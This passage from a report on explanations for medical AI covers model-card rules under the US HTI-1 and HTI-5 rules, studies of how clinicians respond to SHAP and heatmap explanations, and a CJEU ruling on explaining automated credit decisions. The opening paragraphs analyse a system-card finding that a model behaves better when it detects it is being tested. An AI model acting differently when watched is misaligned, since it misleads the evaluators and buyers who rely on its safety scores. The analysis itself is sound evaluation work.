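The opening sentence is a representation claim. The features might respond to any artificial-sounding text, not specifically to tests, despite their labels. The next sentence is a use claim, because the model's behaviour changed when the researchers changed the features. The caveats at the end limit both claims, though a hurried reader may mistake them for routine modesty.

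A hospital's purchasing committee could reasonably conclude from this passage that the laboratory's ordinary safety tests may make the model look better than it is, because the model seems to behave better when it detects that it is being tested. The committee should therefore give less weight to the safety scores elsewhere in the card and test the vendor's product on material that looks like everyday work, such as real referral letters with the names removed.

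The committee could not conclude that 5% of the product's answers would be harmful on its wards. Researchers often design simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. Suppressing features also puts the model into a state it might never reach on its own. And the laboratory would define "harmful", which might include help with making weapons but not a missed drug interaction.

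A technical adviser to the committee should also ask how many conversations the researchers ran. With 100 in each condition, the reported increase would be from two harmful responses to five, which could easily be chance. With 5,000 in each, it would be from 100 to 250, which is very unlikely to be chance. The adviser should ask whether the researchers tried suppressing random features of similar strength as a control. If that had raised the rate to 4%, most of the increase would have nothing to do with recognising tests.

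A lawyer might represent someone who followed the product's advice and came to harm. The passage would help show that the laboratory knew by the date of the card that its tests might understate harmful behaviour, and would give the lawyer a good reason to request the full results. It would not show why the model gave this client that particular advice. An opposing expert would point out that the researchers studied simulated conversations with altered activations, possibly in a different version of the model.

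The laboratory decides which results go into its system card, so a single reassuring experiment could be the only one the researchers ran or the clearest of ten. Few outsiders can repeat the work, because they would need access to the model's activations.

### The American requirement for health software

The US federal government required a form of model card for some health software, but is withdrawing the requirement just under two years after it took effect.

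The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, runs a certification program for electronic health record software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the program as voluntary, but the National Law Review explains that health care providers need certified products to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments. ONC cites survey data in which 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

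ONC introduced the card requirement in a rule known as HTI-1, which it published in January 2024. The requirement applied from January 2025 to predictive tools in certified products, which might warn of sepsis or estimate a patient's chance of readmission. Developers had to let users see 31 "source attributes" for each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises what these covered:

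- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it was meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. Simpler decision aids based on published evidence, such as a reminder that follows a guideline, needed a shorter list of attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to be able to read the attributes in plain language, on the screen or through a link. It also lists attributes for whether a decision aid used demographic data, social circumstances or health assessments.

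ONC called these "model card" requirements. Like the original model card, they covered a tool's purpose, data and performance but not what the model computes internally, so a developer could meet them without examining any activations.

### ONC's case against its own rule

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the source attributes and the risk management duties. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported in October 2026 that the final version was much narrower than the proposal. ONC removed 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 it had proposed, and kept all the privacy and security criteria it had planned to drop. But it went ahead with its plan for the source attributes, which stop being compulsory on December 28, 2026.

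ONC set out its reasons in the Federal Register (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered them in a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026).

| ONC's reason | Support that ONC offered | Bonta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most clinical users lack the time or technical background for source attributes | A letter from an association of software developers, and a lack of public evidence that anyone used them | Providers told his office that they want clear information from vendors; if cards are hard to use, ONC should revise them |
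| The expected benefits have not appeared | A lack of published research showing better choices of AI tools | Providers' support for transparency is a reason to keep pursuing it |
| Other companies selling similar AI tools face no such duty | The same association's letter, and the limits of ONC's legal authority | Nearly all hospitals use certified software, so ONC's standards influence the whole market |
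| The requirements hold back innovation | Reports from developers | Hospitals adopt tools they trust, and they will bear a burden of their own if the information disappears |

ONC also cited a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Bonta replied that, according to the courts, a presidential order does not excuse an agency from justifying a change to its rules.

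ONC's claim about use matters most to people who write documentation. ONC wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence indicating that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. This describes only what ONC had seen and doesn't show that nobody had used the attributes. The proposal's discussion of source attributes mentions no survey of hospitals and no access logs.

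Elsewhere in the same proposal, ONC did cite usage figures to show that clinicians used a function for merging records from other providers. In test results for 2024, customers of Epic, a large vendor, had reconciled 66 million medications and 7 million allergies. Vendors can evidently count how often people use at least some functions, but ONC gave no figure for how often anyone opened source attributes. Figures like Epic's may become scarcer, because HTI-5 limits the reporting of real-world test results to the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

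The developers' association wrote its letter in April 2025, less than four months after the requirement took effect. Its members may well know how their customers behave, but they also had to pay for compliance. According to the National Law Review, ONC still relied in the final rule on developers' reports that most clinical users had not engaged with the attributes.

When ONC introduced HTI-1, it estimated that better sepsis detection alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, reasoning that hospitals with more information would choose more accurate models. By December 2025 it had found no research showing that hospitals were evaluating AI tools any better, and it concluded that HTI-1 was not producing the expected benefits. This was early to judge a ten-year forecast, since hospitals had had the attributes for less than a year and do not replace their software every year.

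Still, ONC's demand for evidence is fair, because it had justified the cost to developers by promising large benefits and could expect some sign of them after a year. University hospitals often publish research on the tools they use, so if a source attribute had led one of them to reject a sepsis model, somebody would probably have wanted to write about it.

The cost of the attributes is no clearer than the benefit. Landi gives an estimate of $1.5 billion in compliance savings, but that figure is for HTI-5 as a whole.

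### California's evidence that hospitals need the information

Bonta's letter draws on an inquiry his office began in August 2022 into racial and ethnic bias in hospitals' decision tools. Many of the hospitals reported relying on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how vendors had built their models, and said vendors often treated important information as proprietary.

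The letter is good evidence that hospitals lack information, but weaker evidence about whether source attributes supplied it. It does not give the number of hospitals or the dates of their answers. The inquiry began more than two years before developers had to provide the attributes, so some of the complaints may describe the situation that HTI-1 was supposed to fix.

The letter also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. Most people would probably agree, even if they had never opened a model card, and members of a coalition devoted to good practice in AI are especially likely to. The survey therefore doesn't contradict ONC's claim about use.

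Bonta's examples of biased tools better illustrate what a card could achieve. The best known is an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. A 2019 paper in *Science* found that it selected Black patients far less often than their health justified. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need, and Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care. A card stating "output: predicted cost of care" would have given an attentive buyer the main clue, without any research into the model's internals.

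Such a card would not show other problems. Some hospitals told Bonta's office that they had removed race from their data, but did not report checking what effect this had. A card for a model trained on such data could truthfully state that race is not an input, and a committee could easily take this to mean that race does not affect the score. But a model can often infer race from other inputs, such as a patient's address and language. Finding out whether this model does so, and whether the inferred race affects the score, would take a probe and a causal test. Neither the nine sections of the original card nor the 31 attributes would have prompted a developer to report such results.

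A simpler test is sometimes enough. In research led by the Los Angeles hospital Cedars-Sinai, which Bonta also cites, two language models suggested medication for a patient with attention deficit disorder when the case did not state the patient's race, but omitted it when the case did. Anyone with access to a model can make that comparison, and a card could report the result in one sentence that a clinician would understand.

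### What low use would mean

If ONC is right that hardly anyone opened the source attributes, the information may have been useless. It may also have been useful but badly presented, or meant for people who need it only a few times a year.

A model card can be opened rarely and still be read by everyone who has to decide about the tool. Suppose a hospital has 15 predictive tools, and each of the six members of a committee reads the attributes on every tool's card once before approving it. That makes 90 readings. If the tools issue 200,000 alerts in the following year, the access log will show about one reading for every 2,200 alerts, which looks like almost total neglect even though the whole committee has read every card. Similarly, few nurses ever look at the validation file for a blood analyser, but the laboratory's director should.

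ONC wrote HTI-1 with both kinds of reader in mind, expecting the attributes to help organisations and professionals decide whether to "implement or use" a tool. A committee decides whether to implement it, while a clinician decides whether to use it for a patient. The developers' reports are about clinicians during care delivery, and they are plausible, since a doctor who has just received a sepsis alert has no time to read about training data. For administrators and committees, ONC pointed only to the lack of public evidence.

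HTI-1 suited neither reader very well. It made the attributes available inside the software, on the screen or through a link. That is convenient for a clinician already using a tool, but a committee needs the information before the hospital signs a contract. A vendor could have sent the attributes to prospective customers in advance, but certification covered what users could see in the product.

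HTI-1's plain-language requirement should have dealt with some of the jargon, but it didn't address the complaint in Crisan and colleagues' interviews that lay readers don't know what to look for. A list of 31 items gives them little idea that a mismatch between the training population and the hospital's own patients matters far more than the tool's release date. A short summary written for one decision would probably work better, for example "tested only on adults in large urban hospitals; check it on your own patients first".

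Hospitals would also have little reason to read model cards if they couldn't tell honest ones from misleading ones. Bonta mentions a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a health AI company over false claims about its products. When hospitals can't judge a card's accuracy, external evidence is more valuable than a better layout. The letter's notes cite a 2021 paper in which Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model independently of its vendor, and a news report that Epic overhauled its sepsis algorithm after criticism of its false alarms. The overhaul came before any rule required source attributes.

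To show that the cards were useless, researchers would have to give them to readers with enough time and training and find that the readers' decisions did not improve. Neither ONC nor Bonta cites such an experiment, though it would not be difficult to run. Researchers could ask purchasing committees to assess several tools, one with a serious flaw that its card disclosed, and give the cards to only half of the committees. If both halves approved the flawed tool equally often, ONC's conclusion would have much better support.

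On current evidence, it was probably a mistake to expect clinicians to read a card at the bedside. ONC withdrew the card requirement before anyone had established whether cards help hospitals choose their tools, which is still unknown.

### What hospitals can still obtain

ONC expects vendors to keep offering many functions after deregulation because customers already use them. That is plausible for functions such as recording a patient's family history, but it can't apply to the source attributes, because ONC argued for removing them on the grounds that nobody seemed to use them. Legal 500 reports that some commenters on the proposal also warned that developers might bring back removed capabilities as premium features.

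Hospitals keep legal duties that depend on the same information. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, they must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. HTI-1 had made it easier to find this out for tools that came with certified software. From December 28, 2026, a hospital will have to get the answer from the vendor in some other way, and Bonta argues that compliance will become much more difficult. (European law has its own duties to inform and explain.)

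A voluntary card is one alternative. According to Bonta's letter, CHAI deployed its own model card in 36 health systems during 2025, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. This shows some demand from hospitals, but not how many people read the cards or whether any hospital rejected a tool because of one. When cards are voluntary, vendors whose tools perform badly have the least reason to fill one in.

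Contracts are the other route, and Legal 500 advises providers to review their software agreements. A hospital could copy the HTI-1 list into its purchasing terms and ask for the answers before it signs. A large hospital group will find this easier than a small rural hospital, which has less bargaining power and may have no one on staff to judge the answers.

The contract could also cover items that neither HTI-1 nor the original model card included. If a vendor claims to know why its model works, or claims that the model ignores race, the hospital can require written evidence. That evidence should state which version of the model the vendor tested, what data and control it used, and whether it ran a causal test or only a probe. The contract should also require the vendor to repeat the test after each update, because a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

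## What clinicians do with explanations

A clinician treating a patient sees a prediction on a screen, sometimes with an explanation beside it, but rarely a model card or a purchasing contract. Researchers have run dozens of studies on how clinicians respond to such explanations, and nearly all of them used input attributions. These are usually SHAP bar charts for laboratory values and other tabular data, and heatmaps for scans. The heatmaps, made with methods such as Grad-CAM, colour the regions that most influenced the output. None of the experiments below gave clinicians SAE features or probe scores, so their results apply to features and probes only by inference.

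### An experiment on ordering blood

Ordering too much blood for an operation ties up a scarce supply, and ordering too little can endanger the patient. Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, tested different ways of presenting a tool that predicts the amount of red blood cells a chest surgery patient will need.

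The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. For each written case, or vignette, they made a decision, saw the tool's advice, and decided again. They saw the advice in three forms, each with six vignettes, and the order of the forms varied between participants:

1. the result only
2. the result with a SHAP chart of the three inputs that contributed most
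3. the result with the SHAP chart and an explanation in clinical language

The measure of acceptance was the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

A score of 0 means the surgeon ignored the advice, and 1 means the surgeon adopted it completely. A surgeon who planned to order four units, was advised to order two and settled on three would score 0.5.

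| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Trust scale | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently", out of 5 | 2.97 | 3.63 | 4.08 |

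The subgroup averages imply 11 faculty members, 9 fellows and 43 residents, and the trust and satisfaction rows are averages weighted by those numbers. Overall, clinicians moved about halfway to the tool's advice when they saw only the result, about 61% of the way with SHAP, and nearly three-quarters with the clinical explanation. Faculty members, the most senior group, changed most. The fellows' increase was not statistically significant, but nine people are too few to learn much from.

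Participants from surgical departments, about 20 of the 63, responded differently, reporting more trust in the tool without measurably following it more. Their trust score rose from 25.1 to 30.9, much like everyone else's, but their weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be chance (p = 0.67). Hur and colleagues found that trust and acceptance were correlated in the sample as a whole, but the surgical group's results are a reason to observe decisions rather than rely on a trust questionnaire alone.

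The experiment cannot show why the clinical explanation worked. The third form added clinical text to everything in the second, and no group saw that text without the chart. Clinicians may have responded to the medical content, or they may find sentences easier to accept than a bar chart.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) gives some reason to suspect the latter. It compared SHAP with another attribution method, Occlusion-1, among medical students and members of the public. Participants reported understanding and trusting the Occlusion-1 explanations more. But when the researchers controlled for format, the only remaining advantage was for Occlusion-1 text over SHAP charts. They concluded that format often matters more than content. This does not settle the question for blood orders, because the study did not test practising surgeons and measured self-reported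 understanding and trust rather than acceptance. Testing a version with fluent clinical text unrelated to the tool's calculation would have settled it.

### Why following advice more often is not better care

Weight of advice doesn't take into account whether the advice is correct. A surgeon who correctly orders four units of blood, then switches to a mistaken recommendation of two, scores 1, the highest score for acceptance. Trust, satisfaction and usability don't account for correctness either, so none of the four measures shows whether patients would have received the right amount of blood.

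Suppose that a clinician and a tool disagree on 100 cases, and that in each case one of them is right. The tool is right in $r$ of the cases. The clinician follows it with probability $a_r$ when it is right and $a_w$ when it is wrong. Compared with ignoring the tool, the expected net number of decisions that improve is

$$r\,a_r - (100 - r)\,a_w$$

If the tool is right in 60 cases and the clinician follows half of its advice whether or not it is right, 10 more decisions are correct. If an explanation raises both probabilities to 75%, the gain is 15. But if the tool is right in only 40 of the cases, the same explanation increases the loss from 10 to 15. An explanation that makes clinicians more willing to follow all advice therefore increases the gain from a good tool and the loss from a poor one. To improve decisions with a poor tool, an explanation has to help clinicians tell good advice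 from bad, which means increasing the difference between $a_r$ and $a_w$.

An experiment can measure that difference only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot in which the tool's advice was always correct. In such a test, anything that persuades people to follow the tool will improve their accuracy, even an explanation with no content. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend studying how people respond to different kinds of AI error.

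Clinicians also remain responsible for advice they follow. *Assessing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows* reports interviews about the same blood-ordering tool. One group emphasised that the physician should confirm the final order and take responsibility for it. This confirmation is a weaker safeguard if the explanation makes the physician less likely to question the tool's number.

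### When the model is wrong

Overreliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong. Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased models, although nobody had established that they did. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they did in a randomised experiment between April 2022 and January 2023.

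Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states to diagnose patients from vignettes and showed them a series of six AI predictions, with or without image-based explanations. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions and explanations. It fell 11.3 points below baseline when they saw biased predictions, and the published results showed that explanations did not mitigate this loss. Assuming the loss is still 11.3 points with explanations, a tool that was biased in this way for more than about 28% of patients would make clinicians less accurate overall.

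The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This was evidence of the bias, and the clinicians could have concluded from it that the model had a bad reason for its answer, but their accuracy did not recover.

There are several possible reasons, and the accuracy figures do not distinguish between them. Some clinicians may not have looked at the explanation. Others may have looked but not understood it, because a highlighted bone shows where the model detected something but not what it detected. Others may have noticed the problem but assumed that the model had information they lacked. A better heatmap might help the second group but not the third.

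The experiment is several years old and tested heatmaps, not the written explanations that language models can produce. Later research still has not shown that attributions reliably protect clinicians from errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs without AI, then with a prediction, then with a prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. The prediction produced nearly all of the gain. With the heatmap added, the neurosurgeons got about seven more readings right out of 875. That difference was not statistically significant and could also have come from seeing the scans again, since the heatmap always came last.

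*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment by Chanda and colleagues in which 116 clinicians diagnosed skin melanoma with help from an AI model. Grad-CAM explanations did not significantly improve the clinicians' accuracy, but their confidence and trust rose notably. This is worrying because a doctor who feels more certain of a wrong diagnosis may be less likely to order another test.

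Gombolay and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation for neurological disorders, including decision trees and similar past cases. Clinicians who found the explanations clearer tended to perform worse, as did those with more experience in neurology. This association shows that asking clinicians which explanation they understand best is a poor way to choose one, though it does not prove that clear explanations caused the worse performance.

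Ellenrieder and colleagues, however, found a benefit from explanations when they studied what radiologists learned from working with accurate and inaccurate AI systems. Radiologists learned false lessons from the inaccurate system when it gave no explanations, and explanations reduced this effect. The radiologists thought aloud as they worked, which may have made them study the explanations more carefully than they would on a busy shift. Ellenrieder and colleagues also measured learning, while Jabbour and colleagues measured the accuracy of each diagnosis. Explanations might therefore help a radiologist who has time to reflect without helping a clinician who has to decide immediately.

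Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied how sonographers respond to predictions and explanations, still describe the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions as "poorly understood". That is a fair assessment of the evidence on accuracy. There is stronger evidence that explanations can increase trust, but as noted earlier, that trust may not be justified.

### What most studies measure

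Gambetti and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of explanations in clinical decision tools, all from well-ranked journals and conferences. More than 80% used methods that explain a model after it has been trained, such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. SHAP was the most common, used in 12 studies. Clinicians' attitudes were mostly positive in 20 studies and neutral in the other 11.

Some of the explanations could still have done harm, because the categories describe only what clinicians thought of the tools. The study by Gombolay and colleagues counts as neutral even though clinicians who found the explanations clearer performed worse. The experiment on biased models by Jabbour and colleagues is not among the 31. The counts alone therefore don't show the most direct evidence that explanations can fail when clinicians need them.

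Most of the studies were also small. The studies had 3 to 116 participants, with a median of about 16, and only nine had at least 30. If 12 of 16 clinicians prefer one explanation to another, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 48% to 93%, so there could be anything from no overall preference to a nearly universal one.

Research on medical images has similar weaknesses. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. The most rigorous of these randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation. One kind, counterfactual images, shows how a scan would have to differ for the model to change its answer. Participants understood and trusted these images more than the alternatives. But they were not medical experts, so radiologists may respond differently.

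Some papers are careful about how much a small study can show. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians at one institution gave SHAP explanations average scores between 3.60 and 4.60 on seven questions. The paper warns against taking these scores as evidence of clinical benefit. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* compared three explanation methods in a study of ten clinicians, only two of whom volunteered to think aloud. It cautions against generalising to other specialties.

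Explanations also take effort to read, and Gambetti and colleagues found that they frequently increase mental load. Practitioners in one diabetes study found SHAP charts too complex and preferred simple bar charts that compared the patient with others and came with suggested actions. In another, clinicians found advice based on existing medical policies easier to understand than machine learning advice with SHAP. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* adds that some health professionals would need substantial time to understand a model and build trust in it, and that participants had rushed through its questionnaire.

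The blood-ordering study is a partial exception. Its participants rated the tool's complexity at 1.97 out of 5 both with and without SHAP. Three inputs on a chart are evidently easier to deal with than a full list, although a complexity rating does not directly measure mental effort.

Clinicians may need help reading SHAP charts, even if they like them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, which interviewed cardiovascular staff, one participant said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." Most participants described the chart as intuitive once someone had explained it, and many liked the colours and the quick overview.

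Another participant approved of the chart because it ranked NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, as the most important input, as the participant would have guessed. Many participants felt that the explanations matched their clinical experience. Such a match is a weak test of a prediction, because a model can give the most weight to the expected marker and still be wrong about the patient. Readers who judge explanations this way will tend to accept a wrong prediction when the reason given for it is familiar.

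### Explanations in intensive care

Intensive care is the most common setting in the survey by Gambetti and colleagues, with ten studies under the broader heading of critical care. Clinicians there make urgent decisions using a lot of data, so an explanation has to be worth the time it takes to read.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The participants saw a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates. For each of two patients, it showed explanations from two methods, each listing the three factors that contributed most to the warning.

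The two explanation methods disagreed on both patients. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's own alarm, but none of the second method's factors matched it. For the other, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The participants were mostly unconcerned, as long as the warning itself was accurate. Six of the 14 said they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation.

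This attitude makes sense for an alert. A nurse told that a patient may be deteriorating will go to the bedside and check, regardless of whether the screen lists heart rate or breathing rate as the reason. The explanation matters more when it affects what happens next. One senior doctor said they would trust the tool to list which patients to see first but not to choose a drug or a dose.

The interviews also show why clinicians are unlikely to catch an unfaithful explanation. Two conflicting lists of factors cannot both be a complete account of the same prediction, but the participants had little reason to work out which was better. If the hospital had installed only one of the methods, nobody would have seen a conflict. Every warning in the interviews was correct, so the participants' tolerance might not extend to a tool that also raised false alarms. They said that too many false alarms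 would destroy their trust.

Clinicians can also accept only part of a treatment recommendation. Gambetti and colleagues describe a study by Sivaraman and colleagues in which 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while using an AI sepsis treatment tool that gave SHAP explanations. The researchers identified four patterns of behaviour: ignore, negotiate, consider and rely. Clinicians who negotiated weighed individual parts of the recommendation and prioritised some of them. The explanations made the tool seem more useful, but the clinicians who valued the tool most treated it as evidence to consider alongside their own assessment.

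Partial acceptance is often good judgement, but it makes a tool harder to evaluate. Suppose a model recommends more fluid and less of a drug that raises blood pressure, and a doctor accepts only the fluid. The patient then receives a combination that neither the model nor the doctor had originally chosen, and tests of the model's full recommendations do not show how well that combination works. An average weight of advice of 0.5 is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that every clinician moved halfway towards the tool's advice, or that half ignored it and half followed it completely. The second case would be more dangerous if the advice were wrong, because half of the clinicians would make the whole error.

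Staff also differ in how much they want to know. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) designed a two-level screen for a tool that recommends ventilator settings. The first level shows how certain the tool is and warns if any of the patient's values are highly unusual. Users who want more can open the second level, which lists the available inputs, the influence of each, and simplified rules that approximate the calculation.

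Four resident physicians and four nurses tried a mock-up in separate groups. Both groups liked the first level. The physicians also found the second level useful, but the nurses found it too detailed. Eight people's opinions of a mock-up cannot show whether the design improves ventilation, but they fit the interviews by Rahman and colleagues. Seven of the 14 participants in those interviews asked for simple, optional and concise explanations, and six wanted to see how certain the tool was or whether it might be biased.

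The screen separates two kinds of information that people often call explanation. A certainty score or a warning about unusual inputs helps a clinician decide whether to rely on the advice. A SHAP chart shows how the inputs contributed to the advice, but the clinician still has to work out whether that is a reason to doubt it. Clinicians may not have time to do this in an emergency, so the warning should come first.

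Clinicians and developers may also disagree about what an explanation is for. Bienefeld and colleagues studied the views of 112 clinicians and developers on a tool that predicts a complication after bleeding in the brain. The developers wanted to understand the model, while the clinicians wanted its output to be clinically plausible. A SHAP chart showing that the model relies heavily on an odd input can therefore satisfy the developers but not the clinicians.

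### From SHAP charts to features and probes

Physicians can use the best-tested feature labels to predict when a feature will be active, but that is different from making better decisions about patients. An interpretability team might hope that features will do better than SHAP because they describe what the model represents. The experiments on input attributions offer some guidance, but how much depends on whether their results come from how an explanation looks or from the information in it.

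The effects of presentation should largely carry over from SHAP scores to SAE features. If clinicians follow advice more readily when it comes with clinical prose, they will probably do so whichever source a language model used to write it. EVEE's written explanations of genetic variants could therefore make readers more willing to accept its predictions, both correct and wrong. Clinicians' time is also just as limited, so an intensive care nurse who finds a list of input scores too detailed is unlikely to want a list of active features.

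Clinicians will probably also judge features by whether they match their expectations. A cardiologist who sees a feature labelled "fluid overload" beside a prediction of heart failure may be reassured, even if nobody has tested whether the model used that feature.

Other results may not apply to explanations based on a model's internal features, because a clinician can check an input more easily than an internal feature. If a SHAP chart shows low haemoglobin as the main reason for a prediction, a doctor can check it in the patient's record. An internal feature does not match any single entry in the record, so the doctor has to rely on its label and cannot see whether the label is wrong.

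Features might expose a model's bad reasons better than heatmaps do. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had to infer from a highlighted region that the model was responding to bone density. A feature could be labelled "low bone density", and a causal test could show that it affected the diagnosis. More clinicians might then recognise the reason as irrelevant, but whether they would also reject the prediction is unknown.

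One study in the survey by Gambetti and colleagues came closer to testing this. Hwang and colleagues showed users parts of a neural network that classifies stages of sleep, including its filters and intermediate activations, along with heatmaps. The explanations helped users confirm the model's predictions but were less helpful in ambiguous cases, where clinicians most need help. The filters were not SAE features with tested labels, so the result suggests only that information from inside a model is not automatically more useful.

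A probe that detects a likely error warns users but does not explain the model's answer. The closest parallel in these studies is the first level of the ventilator screen, which shows a certainty score and warns about unusual values. Both groups of users liked these features, but the study did not test whether they heeded the warnings. Whether users heeded a probe's warnings would depend heavily on how often those warnings were right, and experiments with SHAP charts provide almost no evidence about how users would respond.

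A trial could test the inference directly. Clinicians would first judge each case alone and then see the advice, as in Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems on rapid triage decisions*, where 32 physicians estimated the chance of survival for 59 critically ill patients before receiving AI advice with or without an explanation. The new trial would randomly assign clinicians to four groups:

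- advice only
- advice with a SHAP chart
- advice with features whose labels and causal effects the researchers had tested
- advice with sham text of the same length and style, unrelated to the model's activations

Some of the advice would be wrong, and the main result would be how often each group followed right and wrong advice. If real features and sham text increased both rates equally, the features would only be making the tool more persuasive. If clinicians shown real features rejected more of the wrong advice and still followed the right advice, the features would be helping them judge the advice. A separate group could see a probe's alarm instead of an explanation.

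Such a trial would have to be larger than most published so far. Researchers would need about 385 judgements of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in how often clinicians follow it. If each clinician saw eight such cases, each group would need at least 48 clinicians, and more in practice because the same person's answers tend to be similar. The median study in the survey had about 16 participants in total.

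Eye tracking could help explain a failure in the proposed trial by distinguishing clinicians who never looked at the features from those who read them and followed the wrong advice anyway. The screen would need to change in the first case, and the explanation would need to be changed or removed in the second. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues used eye tracking with 19 intensive care physicians who received both safe and unsafe advice (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*).

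The choice of errors in the trial would matter as much as the number of participants. If a model misdiagnoses a patient because it relies on bone density, a feature can reveal the mistake. If the model weighs every relevant sign correctly but the patient has an unusual disease, the features will look reasonable. A trial that included only the first kind of error would make features look more protective than they would be on a ward, so the researchers should include both kinds and report the results separately.

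## What lawyers and courts need from an explanation

A lawyer usually reads an explanation after a decision has been made, whereas a doctor reads one to decide what to do for a patient. The lawyer's client wants to overturn the decision, get compensation for it or keep it out of evidence. To contest a refusal, the lawyer has to know which facts about the client led to it. Assigning responsibility requires finding the point where a developer, a hospital or a doctor should have acted differently. A judge ruling on whether the explanation is admissible needs to know how often the method behind it is wrong. Unlike most readers on a ward, an opposing lawyer will also look for faults in every sentence.

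### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

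The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight in her score. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not let her understand how the score came about. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the company had done its duty, although it had told her nothing new. CK went to court again, and that court noticed that the information the company had given her showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy.

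The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what CK was entitled to. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU held that the company must give a concise, easily understood explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The CJEU derived this from the right to contest an automated decision, which is hard to use without knowing the reasons for the decision.

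The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. The company's statement about equal weighting was short and easy to follow, but it did not appear to describe the assessment that led to the refusal. If the Austrian court confirms that the two results differed, the company must also explain the difference.

The CJEU also held that a company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A developer could publish every weight of a neural network, and CK would learn nothing from this perfectly faithful account. Complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, either. This standard is hard to meet for anyone who makes such decisions with a large neural network, since researchers cannot yet give a short and complete account of how one reaches an answer.

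The Austrian court had asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed the data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The company would also supply scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. For a simple scorecard, most of the list would fit on a page. The CJEU did not adopt the list as a minimum.

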